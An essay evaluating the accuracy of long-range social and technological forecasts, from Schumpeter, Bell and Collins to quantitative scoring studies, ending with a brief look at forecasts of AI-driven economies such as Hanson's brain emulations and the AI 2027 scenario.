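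Joseph Schumpeter thought big companies turn innovation into routine work for salaried specialists, which makes the individual entrepreneur less important. He expected shareholders to replace owners who run their own factories, and thought few people would fight politically for a business in which they only hold shares. He also thought capitalism produces a large class of intellectuals who, according to Econlib's *Joseph Schumpeter ekonomialaria*, make their living by attacking private property. Unlike Marx, who expected exploited workers to overthrow capitalism, Schumpeter expected it to lose defenders and gain critics until a central authority took control of production, which is what he meant by socialism.

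For a few years Schumpeter seemed right. Britain's Labour government nationalised coal, the railways and steel between 1946 and 1951. But from the 1980s governments in most rich countries privatised such companies. Lipset and Bence (1994), in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, observed that the socialist and social democratic parties of the advanced countries had all given up socialist objectives and endorsed the market economy. No rich country has adopted socialism in Schumpeter's sense.

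Some of his admirers still think the forecast is coming true. The Fraser Institute (2023), a Canadian free-market think tank, points to the growth of government and to anti-capitalist views on university campuses. Government spending in the United States has risen from about a fifth of GDP around 1940 to well over a third. But much of the increase pays for pensions and health care, and private companies still decide what to produce. The campus evidence supports only an earlier step in his argument, that intellectuals would turn against capitalism. If they have been hostile to it for eighty years without bringing about socialism, the argument's weak step is the one from their hostility to public ownership.

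A better defence is that Schumpeter hedged. He put "inevitably" in quotation marks, as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Can Capitalism Survive?* (2022), and explained that he meant only what would happen if the tendencies he observed continued and nothing else intruded. That makes his statement closer to a projection than a forecast. He also called a century a "short run" in such matters, so nobody can finally refute him before 2042, though he would need a sharp reversal by then to be proved right.

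Schumpeter was less guarded about socialism. He wrote, "Can socialism work? Of course it can", which The New York Review of Books' *Joseph Schumpeter* quotes alongside his first answer. Lipset and Bence nevertheless list him with Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek among the economists who thought socialist planning necessarily inefficient, which is hard to reconcile with that statement.

### Bell on jobs, knowledge and power

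The American sociologist Bell, from whom Kahn and Wiener took the idea of a post-industrial society, developed the idea most fully in *The coming of post-industrial society* (1973). He expected such a society to emerge within thirty to fifty years, or by some point between 2003 and 2023.

Daniel Bell attributed the shift to post-industrial society to a change in where innovation comes from. In an article for physicists, *Welcome to the post‐industrial society* (1976), he argued that industrial societies had relied on "random" inventions, whereas post-industrial ones rely increasingly on the codification of theoretical knowledge. Edison could develop electric lighting with little theory, but nobody can design a computer chip without solid-state physics. Such an economy needs more scientists, engineers and other professionals and fewer factory workers, and most of its jobs are in services.

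Bell was right about jobs. In his 1999 foreword, quoted in New Learning Online's *Daniel Bell on the Post-Industrial Society*, he reported that manufacturing's share of the American labour force had fallen from 26 per cent to nearly 15 per cent in twenty-five years. By 2025, manufacturing made up about 8 per cent of jobs outside farming. The share of professional and technical workers rose from about 14 per cent of the workforce in 1970 to roughly a quarter in the mid-2020s, although the comparison is rough because job classifications changed.

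The fall in manufacturing's share of jobs was not hard to foresee. On payroll figures, which differ slightly from Bell's, the share had already dropped from about 33 per cent in 1953 to 24 per cent in 1973. Continuing that fall in a straight line to 2023 gives 2 or 3 per cent, and continuing it at a constant percentage rate gives about 11. The actual share was between the two, so a forecaster could have got the direction right and the size roughly right by extending the trend, without any theory.

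Bell also made predictions about power, and these were less accurate. In chapters titled "The subordination of the corporation" and "Who will rule?", he expected the university, or some similar institute, to be the central institution of the next hundred years, as the business firm had been for the previous hundred. *On Post-Human Society*, a review of the book in Dissent, interpreted him as predicting that trained experts would replace wealthy owners as decision-makers and would not be motivated by profit.

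American companies now carry out more than three-quarters of the country's research and development and universities about a tenth, although universities still do the largest share of basic research. Owners have not lost control to experts either. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Many founders of technology companies got their start through their expertise as engineers, but their power comes from their shares. The economist James K. Galbraith describes something similar in *Convergence Theory and Contemporary Trends* (2020). In his account, digital designers and engineers allied themselves with outside investors and the Department of Defense, and extracted value that industrial corporations had previously controlled.

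Reviewers have mostly been kind to Bell. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Daniel Bell Keeps Getting It Right* quotes him as denying that changes in social structure determine politics or culture, and AEI's *The Arrival of Post-Industrial Society* finds his central idea now so familiar that it seems hackneyed. His denial is a fair answer to anyone who blames him for missing political events. It doesn't excuse his view of the corporation, because he set out to forecast the social structure and counted the economy as part of it.

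### The convergence of East and West

If technology was moving power from owners to trained managers, the same might happen under communism. That was the starting point of convergence theory, which the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen put as a question in the title of a 1961 article, *Do Communist and Free Economies Show a Converging Pattern?*

In *The New Industrial State* (1967), John Kenneth Galbraith made the best-known case that the capitalist and Soviet economies would become more alike. He argued that modern products take so much time and capital to develop that large companies can't leave prices and demand to chance, so they plan and work closely with the state. He expected Soviet planners to give managers more freedom, because the economy was becoming too complex to direct entirely from Moscow. According to *Convergence*, a Time essay from the period, Galbraith also thought that advanced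 industrialisation would inevitably bring the Russians more intellectual curiosity and freedom.

Zweynert, in *Shestidesyatniki Economics, the Idea of Convergence, and Perestroika*, distinguishes this economic argument from a moral one. The moral argument was as much a wish as a forecast. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin thought both systems so defective that mankind needed a blend of the two, and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov hoped in 1968 that convergence would help end the arms race.

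The two systems became more alike as both moved toward markets, rather than meeting in the middle. Private firms produced about 5 per cent of Russian output in 1991 and about 70 per cent by 2000, while Western governments were selling state companies and loosening controls on finance. The theory correctly predicted that the gap would narrow but not where the two sides would meet, so its score depends on which prediction is evaluated. Political freedom followed in much of central Europe, but Russia and China now combine markets with authoritarian rule. These outcomes support Bell's refusal to derive politics from economic structure.

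James Galbraith concedes that "as a matter of naive prediction, the theory has not done well". He defends it as analysis, arguing that Germany, Japan, South Korea and China took a middle path between unregulated capitalism and rigid planning and became industrial leaders. These are important cases, but he picked them after they had succeeded. Yugoslavia also tried to combine socialism with markets, and it broke up. A fair test would require naming the countries on the middle path before anyone knew how they would fare.

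The theory may also have affected its own outcome. In 1963 the leading Soviet economics journal called it "pseudoscientific", but *The New Industrial State* appeared in the Soviet Union only two years after its first publication. Zweynert argues that researchers at a Moscow institute kept the idea alive, often while pretending to refute it, and that it became a central inspiration for Mikhail Gorbachev's perestroika reforms. If so, a forecast that the two systems would grow together helped inspire the reforms that brought down the Soviet system.

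### Collins on the Soviet empire

Few specialists foresaw the end of the Soviet Union. Lipset and Bence report that in 1987 virtually all Western experts believed Gorbachev's reforms would stay within the communist system. But the sociologist Randall Collins had been arguing since 1980 that the Soviet Union would break up.

He started from a theory of state power he had published in 1978. In it, a government's power depends on whether it can concentrate more military force at any point within its borders than a rival can. Brzechczyn, in *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu*, a Polish comparison of two forecasts of communism's fall, sets out the theory's five principles:

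- Bigger and richer states defeat smaller and poorer ones, and expand.
- "Marchland" states, which have few neighbours and natural barriers, have an advantage over states with neighbours on all sides.
- A state in the middle that faces enemies on several fronts tends to fragment, as medieval Germany and Italy did.
- When marchland and central states fight, the marchland states absorb the central ones or turn them into buffers.
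- An empire disintegrates when military control costs more than it can afford. Ruling foreign peoples also weakens the army's morale and the government's legitimacy.

The first two principles explained Russia's rise. Moscow lay near the north-eastern edge of Russian settlement and had fewer neighbours than the other principalities, which it absorbed between about 1390 and 1520. The Soviet Union had lost both advantages by the Cold War, when it faced NATO in the west and China in the south. By Collins's figures for the 1970s, its opponents outweighed it.

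| | Soviet Union and allies | Opponents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (NATO and China) | 478 million | 1,453 million | 3.0 |
| Output (NATO only) | $1,027 billion | $3,815 billion | 3.7 |
| Soldiers on active service | 5.5 million | 9.3 million | 1.7 |

Collins concluded that Russia would in the long run break into smaller countries. The breakup would not begin until a military defeat or political crisis, and would then accelerate. He expected the Soviet Union to split along the borders of its fifteen republics, because each already had its own nominal government. It did so in December 1991. Sovietologists, liberals and Russian dissidents had all responded coolly to his lectures, and the essay was not published until 1986.

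His dates were much looser. Lipset and Bence quote him as putting the likelihood of extensive decline "very high before the 21st century", while Brzechczyn quotes a passage in which the fragmentation runs through the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries. The two quotations are compatible if he expected decline first and break-up later, but in that case the break-up came earlier than he forecast. His chapter *The future decline of the Russian Empire* (1986) states that geopolitical patterns take effect in sudden jerks over fifty years to several centuries.

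So long a range makes a forecast easier to get right. Suppose that an empire of this kind has a one-in-ten chance of breaking up in any decade. The chance that it breaks up within a given period is then

20 years: 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent

200 years: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

A forecast of break-up within two centuries hardly improves on the baseline. Collins deserves more credit for pointing to the fifteen republics and for expecting serious decline by 2000. The accelerating break-up he predicted has stopped for now. Russia retook Chechnya after 1999 and has since tried to expand into Ukraine.

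The cause he gave is also open to dispute. He argues in the chapter that changes of borders and imperial control almost always involve wars, but the Soviet Union dissolved with little fighting. It had recently withdrawn from a failed war in Afghanistan, which fits his idea of overextension, and "political crisis" is broad enough to cover what happened in Moscow. But he expected strong separatist movements only after central power broke down. Mass movements formed in the Baltic republics in 1988, and Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, while Gorbachev was still in control. A defender can reply that military costs had forced Gorbachev to reform in the first place.

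Even sympathetic readers disagree about what Collins said. Lipset and Bence credit him with seeing that the Soviet public and elite had lost faith in communist ideology, but Brzechczyn quotes him as writing that Soviet indoctrination worked and promoted general acceptance of it.

Collins defended his forecast in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1995. *Dear wsnetters*, a post to a sociologists' mailing list, suggested that anyone who checked his pre-1990 writings might question how much he had really predicted. Sanderson (1995) replied in *re: collapse* that Collins had certainly made the prediction, but perhaps by luck and possibly with the wrong explanation.

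That doubt is reasonable because Brzechczyn's second forecaster, the Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak, also predicted the fall of communism around 1980, from nearly the opposite theory. Nowak saw conflict between rulers and citizens as the driving force. In his theory, each revolt fails but wins some concessions, the rulers then tighten control again, and the next revolt draws in more people, until the government has to compromise instead of repressing it. Collins treated such internal conflict as a result of geopolitical weakness, whereas Nowak treated foreign aggression as a result of internal conflict. The Soviet collapse fulfilled both predictions, so we can't use it alone to determine which theory is right.

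### Kuran on hidden preferences

The economist Timur Kuran thinks that revolutions will continue to surprise people. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, published in 1989, the year the Berlin Wall fell, he argued that people who dislike their government hide their dislike as long as the opposition seems weak. He called this *preference falsification*. A government can therefore look unshakeable and still lose its support after a trivial event.

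For example, suppose a town has ten residents, one of whom protests whatever the others do. The other nine want the government to go, but each will protest only after seeing enough people in the square. Two of them need to see two protesters, and the other seven need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine respectively. With only one protester there, everyone else stays at home. Now suppose a rise in the price of bread angers one of the two who needed to see two protesters, and she now needs to see only one. She joins, which makes two and brings out the neighbour who was waiting for two. That makes three, which brings out the next, and soon all ten are in the square.

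Nine of the ten residents are exactly as discontented as they were the day before, when an observer would have seen only one dissenter. Afterwards everybody admits to having wanted change all along, so the revolution looks inevitable. *Why Revolutions Appear Out Of Nowhere* (Appel, 2011) applied the idea to the Egyptian uprising. It also fits Bangladesh, where student protests over job quotas began in July 2024 and the government fell about five weeks later.

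Kuran repeated this argument in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), in the same journal issue as Collins's defence. The two disagree less than their titles suggest. Collins claimed to know that the Soviet state was becoming fragile, while Kuran claimed that nobody can know which small shock will set off a collapse, or when. Military overstretch could be one thing that lowers people's thresholds for joining the opposition.

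But hidden preferences don't fully excuse the experts, because some of the evidence didn't depend on what people were willing to say. Lipset and Bence describe how, in the 1970s and 1980s, the demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet sources to show that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger. They blame the neglect of such evidence partly on politics and partly on the questions scholars asked. Specialists wanted to explain how the Soviet system worked, so they looked for what kept it stable.

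Perhaps the most accurate description, according to Lipset and Bence, came from a journalist who assumed that people were hiding their preferences. In 1977 Bernard Levin wrote in the London *Times* that the future leaders of the revolt were already working as model Soviet officials and had admitted the truth about their country only to themselves. He expected no barricades or gunfire in the streets. He insisted that nobody could guess the date, but suggested 14 July 1989 "for neatness' sake".

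### Slow trends and political decisions

Lipset and Bence quote Bell's distinction between *crescive* changes, which build up gradually and largely by themselves, and *enacted* changes, which rulers decide on. Bell thought sociologists could chart the first kind but often failed to predict the second. Someone who knew the Soviet Union's resources could guess that growth would slow, but could not deduce from them that the Communist Party would choose Gorbachev in 1985 or that he would decline to use force in Eastern Europe.

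The four forecasts mostly support Bell's view. Workers continued to move into services for decades, while elected governments reversed the nationalisations that had seemed to confirm Schumpeter. But slow changes can also surprise theorists. Lipset and Bence recall that until recently Marxist and non-Marxist scholars agreed that industry, cities and education would weaken ethnic loyalties. Instead, nationalism grew and helped to break up the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. This was the kind of gradual social change Bell thought sociologists could chart, but they had derived its direction from a theory of modernisation, whereas occupational forecasters could use census counts of jobs going back generations.

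### Which forecasts do people remember?

Well-known forecasts are a poor sample. Few people outside sociology would know of Collins's essay if the Soviet Union had survived, and nobody has counted the theorists who predicted the end of states that still exist. Schumpeter and the elder Galbraith were already famous, so people remember their misses too. The mistaken consensus about ethnicity belongs to no single author and rarely appears in lists of failed predictions. These biases run in different directions, and four cases can't establish a success rate for social theory.

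One remedy is to track a single theorist's forecasts. Collins later forecast that capitalism would collapse as technology put people out of work. *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, a review, finds the underlying theory too simple and classes this second forecast as a warning rather than a prediction. Such labels are fairer if evaluators assign them before the outcome is known, and the second forecast should count as much as the first in judging his method.

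A better remedy is to find a group who answered the same question in advance. In 1969 the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski published a collection in which fourteen authors considered the Soviet future. By Lipset and Bence's count, six of them thought collapse a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. Their breakdown implies that four of the six non-academics held this view, but only two of the eight scholars did. These numbers are tiny, and calling collapse a serious possibility is not the same as forecasting it. But the fourteen wrote two decades before the collapse, so Brzezinski could not have chosen them for having been right.

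## What do studies that score many long-range forecasts together show?

Several researchers have collected many long-range forecasts and scored each collection by a single rule. In most of these studies, between a third and a half of the forecasts came true, but the share depends heavily on the rule used.

### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared more than 1,500 published predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were "in the process of fulfilment". Counting predictions still in process was generous, since a prediction can stay in that state indefinitely.

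General technical expertise made forecasters slightly more accurate at most, and expertise in the particular technology made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, which is surprising because predicting no change is usually safer. Perhaps people mainly bother to predict no change when others expect something new, as when a sceptic insists that aeroplanes will never carry passengers.

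### Several hundred forecasts scored by date

Muehlhauser commissioned Bryce Space and Technology, an American consultancy, to run a similar test on more recent forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 769 forecasts from sixteen documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth* and reports by the UN and NASA. Her team managed to check 435 of them.

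A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1980 forecast put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000, so it succeeded if the world reached that number between 1994 and 2006. The world reached it in about 2002. If forecasters gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it.

By this standard 152 forecasts, or 35 per cent, succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. The last column covers only events that eventually happened.

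| Method | Successes | Success rate | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in data | 38 of 80 | 48% | 5.4 |
| Judging trends without figures | 15 of 37 | 41% | 7.3 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5.0 |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 6.7 |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 10.1 |

Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21 per cent of the time. Trends, models and scenarios had higher success rates than this, but expert opinion did slightly worse. Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but she tested only whether any method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method can pass that test without being better. The baseline was also easy to beat, because the imaginary guesser picked dates with no knowledge of the subject. Muehlhauser did not find this baseline convincing.

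The higher success rate of quantitative trends depends heavily on one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, where 19 of 28 forecasts were right. It accounts for half of the successes. Without it, the rate drops to 19 of 52, or 37 per cent, about the same as for models. NASA may have had an unusual advantage because it made many of the decisions in the field it was forecasting.

Mullins also looked for a combination of method, subject, distance and origin that would predict a forecast's accuracy, and found none. But she accepted only formulas that explained at least four-fifths of the variation in accuracy. Very few formulas for human affairs could pass that test, so these features may still matter.

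### Polling experts repeatedly

Nearly all the expert forecasts in the table come from a 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at RAND. They used the *Delphi method*, which RAND researchers had developed to collect expert judgement without a meeting. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and anonymously. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and ask anyone who gave an unusual answer to explain it. The experts read the explanations and answer again. The process usually takes two to four rounds.

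Suppose seven engineers forecast when cargo ships will routinely cross oceans without a crew. They answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 and never. The organisers report the middle answer, 2040, and the range of the middle half of answers, 2032 to 2060. The engineer who said "never" explains that insurers will refuse to cover such ships. Two others, who had not thought of insurance, choose later dates. The first engineer reads why they expect insurers to eventually cover the ships, and changes her answer to 2070.

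Anonymity makes it harder for a senior colleague to sway the rest. But answers tend to converge from round to round, and some experts may move towards the middle only because they dislike standing out. In a 1999 review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than ordinary discussion groups. Those experiments used short-term forecasts or factual questions, so they are weak evidence of how well Delphi groups predict dates decades away.

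Gordon and Helmer asked their panels about scientific breakthroughs, automation, population, space, weapons and the prevention of war. Of the 61 forecasts that Mullins could check, 11 (18 per cent) succeeded. Her rule was strict, because many of the date ranges covered only the middle half of the panel's answers. But if the panel's disagreement had been a good measure of the uncertainty, about half of the events would have fallen inside those ranges. Some forecasts were also hard to interpret. One was that armies would use a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

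A smaller Delphi study did better. In 1981 its panel considered eighteen possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, thirteen of the predictions had proved right. Random guessing would get at least thirteen right about one time in twenty.

Japan has run national Delphi surveys roughly every five years since 1971, in which thousands of specialists estimate when hundreds of developments will occur over the next thirty years. When the organisers later checked the first survey, about two-thirds of the developments had happened at least in part, but fewer than a third had happened fully, so counting partial successes more than doubled the score. The organisers also checked only whether a development had happened, not when, which is an easier standard than Mullins's rule about dates.

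### Are futurists' records "fine"?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test the predictions of people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb Research, a consultancy, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and rated each one right, wrong or ambiguous. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it).

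The table gives the results from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions thirty or more years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed they looked as far ahead as the same author's dated predictions did on average. Difficult predictions are those rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, excluding ambiguous ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, ignoring ambiguous | Right, counting ambiguous as wrong | Difficult ones right |
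|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky judged the overall forecasting record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "fine". He found Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. He wrongly expected that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface.

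A review of well-known futurists, chosen from a Wikipedia list, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It rated the predictions of the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent accurate, those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and those of the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Predictions by others, such as Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were mostly too vague to score.

The two reviews disagree partly because they scored different people, and both ways of choosing them may be biased. A reader of Karnofsky's post suggested that science fiction writers with ridiculous predictions would not have become classic authors, which would make the Big Three look better than science fiction writers in general. Futurists, by contrast, may become famous by making dramatic claims that rarely come true.

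The harsher reviewer added some people with better records, including the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his settled bets. Caplan mostly bet against other people's wild claims, which is a good way to be right but doesn't help much in foreseeing large changes. The reviewer concluded that accurate forecasters tend to know their subjects in depth. That is plausible, but the reviewer picked these people from memory because they had done well, and Wise, using a much larger sample, found no benefit from specific expertise.

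The reviewers also treated vague claims differently. Arb sometimes gave credit for a statement that something "may well" happen, but the harsher reviewer refused to count such statements as predictions. Heinlein wrote that a giant radar network and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb at first scored this as right. After a reader objected, the data collector changed the score to ambiguous and agreed that most entries were far from being questions with clear answers.

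Karnofsky left ambiguous cases out of his percentages, while the harsher reviewer counted a near miss as a miss. Counting all of Arb's ambiguous cases as wrong lowers the three writers' combined score from 44 to 37 per cent, which is far too small a drop to explain the gap between them and Kurzweil. Selection and the treatment of vague claims probably matter more.

Partial credit makes a larger difference to Kurzweil's own score. He counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, one group of volunteers rated 30 per cent of his predictions for that year as true or partly true, and 57 per cent as false or partly false. Karnofsky, who used the ratings of all the assessors, reported about as many true or partly true predictions as false or partly false ones. The harsher reviewer would accept only predictions that were true as written.

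Scorers using the same scale can disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI language model extract and score the predictions in one Asimov article. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions they both found. One article is a tiny sample, but differences of a few percentage points between futurists' scores mean little.

Karnofsky's verdict is fair for Asimov and Clarke, who got about half of their difficult predictions right. It doesn't apply to futurists in general, since Heinlein got almost none of his right. There is also no baseline for any of the three, because nobody asked other people the same questions at the time.

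### Asking everyone the same questions

Tetlock avoided that problem by giving specialists and generalists identical questions. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed estimates that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 of the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Both events are rare, and the researchers chose them to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success.

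They measured accuracy with the *AUC*, which is the chance that a forecaster had given a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that acquired nuclear weapons than to a randomly chosen country that did not, with ties counting half. Perfect forecasts score 1. A forecaster who gave every country the same low probability would score 0.5, despite being nearly right about most of them.

According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a discussion of the results, specialists had an AUC of 0.97 on nuclear weapons over 25 years, and generalists 0.89. This means that specialists put about 3 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 11 per cent for generalists. Their lead grew as the forecasts looked further ahead. Borders were harder to forecast, with an AUC of only 0.86 even over five years, though it never fell below 0.75. Specialists did no better than generalists on borders.

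These are the best results for experts in any of the long-range studies. But the AUC measures only whether forecasters ranked countries correctly. Someone who gave 90 per cent to every country that acquired the weapons and 80 per cent to all the others would score a perfect 1, while greatly overestimating the danger. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that easy questions and unusually gifted experts may both have contributed to the results. Only Pakistan and North Korea have carried out a first nuclear test since 1988, so the result depends on very few events. Another commentary, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, praises the systematic test but notes that it covers just two slow-moving topics.

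Igor Grossmann and colleagues used a stricter benchmark for social scientists' forecasts in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). In the first of two tournaments, 86 teams received past monthly data in spring 2020 and forecast the next twelve months of American trends such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. The benchmark was a set of simple statistical models that used the historical average, assumed that the latest value would persist, or extended a straight line.

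On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams were more accurate if they had expertise in the topic, came from several disciplines, used simpler models or relied on past data. The researchers did not assign these features at random, so better forecasters may have preferred such methods.

A year is too short to test a theory of slow change. Suppose a theorist correctly expects trust in government to fall by half a point a year, while monthly surveys fluctuate by two points. After a year, her forecast is only half a point closer than one that assumes no change, and the noise easily hides her advantage. After twenty years, it is ten points closer. The tournament shows that training in social science is not enough to beat a simple baseline, but it can't show that social theory is useless over decades. Anyone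 who claims that the advantage appears later needs long-range evidence for it.

### Subject and distance

Forecasts of military technology have the highest overall score. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources from the 1990s and 2000, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Karnofsky puts the overall accuracy at 76 per cent.

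Kott and Perconti's figure is about twice Mullins's, largely because their standard was easier to meet. They counted a forecast as entirely true if any advanced country had a fully tested system, sold one commercially or used one experimentally, even if armies had not widely adopted the technology. They had a good reason for this, since armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment, but the different standards mean the two scores can't be compared.

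Differences within a single study are more informative. Forecasts about collecting and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other physical technologies. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* found the same pattern among the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast. In Mullins's sample, the success rate was 41 per cent for population, 40 per cent for natural resources and 37 per cent for technology, but 19 per cent for the economy. More than half of the economic forecasts came from games and scenarios, which did poorly overall, so the method may explain some of the difference.

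Studies disagree about whether forecasts succeed less often the further ahead they look. An earlier study of technology forecasts, by Fye and colleagues in 2013, found that 38 to 39 per cent succeeded up to ten years ahead and only 14 per cent beyond that. Mullins found almost no decline, with 34 per cent succeeding at ten years, 33 per cent at eleven to twenty, and 36 per cent at longer distances. Both studies allowed an error of 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. A flat success rate under this rule doesn't mean forecasters can date distant events as precisely as near ones.

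Muehlhauser checked the 2005 figures from Tetlock's earlier work and found that expert accuracy had declined *towards* chance, by less than he had expected, although people often cite that work as proof that accuracy falls to chance within five years. Most of the forecasts that Tetlock then called long-term covered only three to five years. How quickly accuracy declines seems to depend on the subject, since forecasts of nuclear weapons stayed accurate for 25 years.

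### Technologies and their social effects

Wise found that Americans had predicted new technologies significantly better than the effects of those technologies. Arb's data allow a rough second test, because they separate predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from Karnofsky's totals gives the second group. The table leaves out ambiguous cases.

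| | Technology right | Economic and cultural effects right |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did better on technology, and the combined gap is still about twelve percentage points if ambiguous cases count as wrong. Muehlhauser's post *Futurism's Track Record* describes the same contrast. His impression from his reading was that futurists had often been right about what would become feasible, though too optimistic about when, but had shown little ability to foresee long-term social consequences or which products would sell. He had not surveyed forecasts systematically and wished someone would, so his impression adds little to the two sets of scores.

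Those scores are weak evidence too. Clarke supplied about 70 per cent of the predictions in the table, and each writer often made several related claims that would succeed or fail together. Kott and Perconti found many forecasts of how armies would fight in 2020 and thought some exceptionally prescient, but left these forecasts out of their test.

Forecasts of social effects may also score worse than forecasts of technology partly because they have to meet a stricter standard. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 had come true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then had not. A forecast of social effects usually requires even more, because the technology has to work, people have to adopt it, and the adoption has to have the expected result. If each step has a 70 per cent chance, the technology arrives 70 per cent of the time, but the expected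 result follows only about 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Forecasters could then do much worse on social effects even if they understood society as well as they understood machines. To test whether they understand society less well, researchers would have to score separately the predicted effects of technologies that people did adopt.

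## What do these errors imply for forecasts of societies with advanced AI?

Several recent forecasts describe societies in which machines can do most or all of the work that people do now. Few of the dates they give have passed, so nobody can fully score them yet. But it is already possible to check whether they repeat the mistakes of older forecasters.

### A society of brain emulations

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is probably the most detailed theory-driven forecast of this kind. Hanson, an economist, starts from one imagined technology, the *brain emulation* or "em". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain that talks and works as that person would. He applies standard theories, mainly from economics, to predict how ems would live. According to MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, he thought ems might arrive within about a century and bring a change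 comparable to the start of farming or industry.

If ems ever exist, three of Hanson's claims are definite enough to check: ems would earn subsistence wages, the economy might double every month, and humans would retire and live on their investments.

The wage claim follows from how easy ems are to copy. If an emulated lawyer costs $2 an hour to run, and firms can make as many copies as they like, competition will push her pay towards $2 an hour, however skilled she is.

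The growth claim relies more on analogy. Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore became 250 times faster at the first transition and about 67 times faster at the second. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. This extrapolates from only two transitions. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,100-fold in a year.

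Hanson (2009) had already defended this method in *The economics of brain emulations*. He argued that technologists may foresee a particular technology in some detail but then mostly rely on amateur intuitions about its effects on society, and that social scientists have better tools for predicting those effects. This is a reasonable answer to the finding that forecasters do worse on social effects than on technology, but it assumes that the tools still work in a society very unlike any they were tested on. The book is best treated as a projection that will remain untested until somebody builds a brain emulation.

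### Three forecasts from 2025

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reached a similar conclusion about wages using a model without ems. He assumed *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defines as making it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He divided work into *bottleneck* work, which is essential for unhindered growth, and *supplementary* work, which isn't. As computing power expands, machines take over all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work. According to Fortune (2026), much of what people do for a living may not be important enough to replace.

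In Restrepo's model, pay settles in the long run at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce the work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. This can happen without wages falling. Suppose workers and computers each produce 100 units, and workers earn what they produce. If computers come to produce 9,900 units while workers still produce and earn 100, labour's share drops from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

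*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a dated scenario rather than a model of the long run. In it, AI companies automate first their programming and then their research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The team wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, so it is fair to judge the scenario by its accuracy. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

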